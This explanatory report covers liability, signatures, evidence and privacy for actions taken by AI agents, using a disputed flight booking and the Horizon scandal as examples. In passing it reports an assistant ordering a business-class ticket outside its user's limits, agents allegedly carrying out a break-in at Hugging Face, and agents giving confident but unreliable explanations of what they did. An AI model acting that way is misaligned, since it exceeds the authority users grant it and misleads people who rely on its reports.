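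Much of the current debate is about the liability of the companies that make the models. In Britain, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less able to spot risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers. The European think tank interface points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a car can drive itself to a certain standard. Under a similar rule for agents, the provider would bear the loss in the first row of the table instead of Ortega. But an assistant's task is far harder to define than a car's, because an instruction like "find me something cheap" is more open to dispute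 than "drive safely".

Australia's Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, which tabled its final report on 24 November. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) summarises Recommendation 22 as requiring that the law be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, none of the more than 40 recommendations is law yet. Recommendation 22 would rule out Air Canada's argument but, as Neely summarises it, does not settle how to divide responsibility among several companies, which is the hard part of Ortega's dispute.

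### A claim about safeguards

Some legal claims do not depend on knowing which agent did what. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result.

METR traced acts to individual agents, but California's theory makes this largely unnecessary because OpenAI ran all of the agents. The state can concentrate on what the company knew beforehand, what precautions it took and whether better ones would have prevented the attack. The useful evidence is likely to be test results, internal warnings and decisions about how to isolate the agents. A perfect signed log of every command would help show what damage the agents did, but it would not be a defence. California's claims are still allegations, and OpenAI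 may dispute both the facts and the legal theory.

Ortega could make a narrower claim of the same type, that the assistant's provider should have checked each order against the user's limits before sending it. Ortega would need to show that the provider made no such check and that one would have stopped the purchase, but would not need to show why the model wrote "business".

### Denying a valid signature

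Engineers use "non-repudiation" to mean that a signature could only have come from a particular private key. A lawyer can accept that and still argue that the key's owner is not bound by the signature, because a thief used the key, the owner made a mistake that the other side should have noticed, or the signer had no authority.

In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a California court refused to enforce an employee's arbitration agreement because the employer had not proved that he signed it. The signature block contained Ruiz's name, a date and a time, but Ruiz did not remember signing. A manager declared that he had signed, without explaining how she knew or showing that only Ruiz could have put the name there. A cryptographic signature would have been much better evidence, but the employer would still have had to explain who could use the key.

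Payment law is often stricter with the company that holds the record. Under the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, the bank's record that someone used the card or app does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed to the payment.

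US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. If Ortega gave the assistant the card, the bank will probably argue that the assistant appeared to have authority, whatever Ortega told it in private. A signed mandate that the bank received before paying would weaken that argument, because the bank would have known the assistant's limits. Whether an AI agent counts as a "person" using the card is unclear.

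### Signatures and seals in the EU

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, which the EU amended in 2024, gives different kinds of signature different legal effects:

| Type | What it needs | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Any electronic data that a person uses to sign, such as a typed name | A court cannot reject it only because it is electronic |
| Advanced signature | A link to an identifiable signer, a key under the signer's sole control, and a way to detect later changes | The same, though it is usually more convincing |
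| Qualified signature | An advanced signature made with a certified device and a certificate from an approved provider | Equivalent to a handwritten signature throughout the EU |
| Qualified seal | Much the same, but for a company or other organisation | Courts presume that the data is intact and came from that organisation |
| Qualified timestamp | A time from an approved provider | Courts presume that the time is accurate and the data unchanged |

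Under eIDAS, only a human being can sign and only an organisation can apply a seal, so an AI agent can do neither in its own name. The airline's software could apply the airline's seal to each receipt, and if the seal were qualified, a disputed receipt would be presumed to be the airline's unless the airline proved otherwise. The 2024 amendment adds a similar presumption about the order and integrity of entries in approved electronic ledgers.

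The "sole control" condition is hard to meet with personal agents. If Ortega's assistant can use Ortega's key without asking, the agency may struggle to show that Ortega controlled the key. It fits the regulation better if Ortega personally signs a mandate and the assistant then acts under its own key. The agent certificates that companies issue to their own software are not qualified, so a court would weigh them like other evidence.

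None of the presumptions covers whether the contents are true. A court would presume that a sealed receipt for an invented business-class order came from the airline, which is what Ortega alleges.

### Machine records in court

In US federal courts, a party that offers a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. For a computer record, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the party do this by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. The rule also covers copies of files, and the committee that drafted it expected experts to verify them by comparing hashes.

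So the airline could have an engineer certify its booking log, and Ortega's lawyer could use a hash to show that a saved order is a true copy. Admission only allows the jury to consider the record, and Ortega can still argue that the log is incomplete, that the engineer misunderstood the system, or that someone stole the key.

Vermont's statute on blockchain records is the closest American law comes to a rule about transparency logs. It presumes that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic and that its date and time are correct, but it expressly does not presume that the contents are true.

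An agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Neely warns that an agent will confidently explain a transaction when asked, but that the explanation is worth very little in a dispute. Under Rule 901, the party offering the explanation would have to show that asking a language model why it bought a ticket produces accurate answers, which nobody has done.

### The Horizon cases

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the harm that can result when courts trust computer records too easily. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the money from the people who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon data. Many lost their homes or savings. A public inquiry reported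 in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

Until 2000, an English prosecutor relying on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament overturned most of the remaining Horizon convictions in 2024, and in January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

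Signed records would have prevented only part of this. If each branch had signed its own transactions with a key that Fujitsu could not use, remote changes would have been easy to detect. But a bug that added up genuine transactions wrongly would still have produced a wrong total with a valid signature, and a court might have trusted that total more because it was signed. The same could happen to Ortega if an airline's sealed log contained a fault. A party that relies on such a log should have to disclose its known errors, software changes and remote-access records, even if the other side cannot yet identify a fault.

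### What companies must record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after sale, and let companies using the system check how it is working. The provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. An agent that books flights is probably in neither group. Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 does not require a signature, a hash chain, or a record of who authorised each action.

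Some industries have stricter rules. US securities regulations require brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with an audit trail of every change. An AI agent that trades shares through a broker will therefore leave a fairly robust record there. The EU's payment directive, PSD2, comes closer to requiring a signature. For most online payments, the customer's bank must generate an authentication code tied to the exact amount and payee, so that changing either one invalidates the code. The code does not cover other details of the purchase, such as the cabin class of a flight.

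No general law in the US or the EU appears to require companies to sign their agents' actions or attest the hardware the agents run on. The closest hardware rule is that qualified signatures must be made with a certified device, but using these signatures is optional. Legislation may follow. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 bill by US Senator Mark Warner that would create a federal framework for consumer agents. For now, companies would keep signed records mostly for commercial reasons or because they expect to need them in a dispute.

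### What the records reveal about the user

The record Ortega would need to win a refund also contains a good deal of information about Ortega. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary web log would show the visits, while a record of the user's request would show all of these personal details.

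If the assistant shows the same identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a bank, those companies or a data broker could combine their records into a profile. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the identifier used to connect records in their audit design makes this possible. A request can also show the airline roughly how large the job is and which agents handled it earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that engineers already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

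One remedy is to give each service a different identifier. The assistant's provider could keep a secret key *k* and compute

identifier = HMAC(*k*, user ‖ service name).

The agency might then know Ortega as 7f3a... and the pharmacy as c91e..., and neither could work out the other's value without *k*. An investigator with a court order could get the provider to match the two. Separate identifiers do not help much if Ortega has to give both companies the same name, email address or card number, and an airline needs the passenger's real name. They are more useful for the many services that an agent only consults, such as a fare-comparison site.

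Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting the shared identifier so that only an auditor can read it, or replacing the list of earlier agents with an opaque reference when a request leaves a company. Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent has authority without learning who gave it, for example when the agent is searching for fares.

### Hiding the contents

As with AP2's checkouts, a shared log can hold just a hash of each record if the agency mixes in a long random value, called a salt, to prevent others from guessing the record's contents. The agency keeps the order and the salt private and produces them in a dispute.

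Kühlewind and Birkholz note that an entry in a log of hashes still shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. If a clinic's booking agent registers one entry per appointment, an observer who knows when a patient was there may be able to guess which entry is theirs.

Selective disclosure lets a user prove part of a signed record without showing the rest. Suppose Ortega's mandate has three fields, each with its own salt:

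```
["x7Qd...", "cabin", "economy"]
["p2Lk...", "max_fare", "399.99 USD"]
["m9Rz...", "purpose", "job interview"]
```

Ortega's software hashes each line separately and signs the list of three hashes. The assistant sends the agency the signed list and the first two lines. The agency hashes those lines, finds both results in the list, and knows that Ortega signed them. It can see there is a third line, but the salt stops it from guessing the contents. If the purpose later matters in court, Ortega can reveal the third line, and the hash will show that Ortega did not invent it afterwards.

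The signed list is identical wherever the assistant presents it, so two companies that compare copies can tell they dealt with the same person. Signing a fresh mandate for each company, with new salts and a new key, avoids this. Somebody also has to decide which fields a service needs, because being able to withhold fields doesn't protect a person's privacy if an airline demands all three before it will sell a ticket.

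### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

If Ortega lived in the EU, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would let Ortega ask the agency to delete personal data that it no longer needed. This request would conflict with the purpose of a transparency log if the log contained that data, because the log is designed to make deletion detectable.

Keeping only salted hashes in the log removes most of the conflict. Once the agency deletes the order and its salt, nobody can connect the remaining hash to Ortega by guessing. Whether that hash still counts as personal data depends on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a bank's shareholders and creditors, that data with names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. By that reasoning, a salted hash may be personal data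 for the agency while it still has the booking, but not for an independent log operator. The European Data Protection Board was stricter in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, advising against putting personal data on a blockchain and rejecting technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase it.

The regulation also limits the right to erasure by letting a company keep data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty. If Ortega complains about the ticket in January, the agency can keep the order until the dispute is over, even if it receives an erasure request in February. How long the agency should keep undisputed records is less clear. The AI Act's minimum of six months is short compared with the six years that English law allows for most contract claims, but storing every customer's detailed requests for six years would create a tempting target for thieves.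 A reasonable compromise would be to delete the conversation early and keep the signed limits, the order and the receipt until the deadline for claims has passed.

Regulators have not worked out how these rules apply to agents. According to Neely's *AI agents* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". It also opened a six-week call for evidence, which it will use to write guidance and a statutory code.

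Encrypted receipts give the user some control over whether the receipts stay readable. Under Sello, Ortega could destroy the private key, which would make the receipts unreadable but leave the log unchanged. Doing so would also destroy evidence that Ortega might need for a refund.
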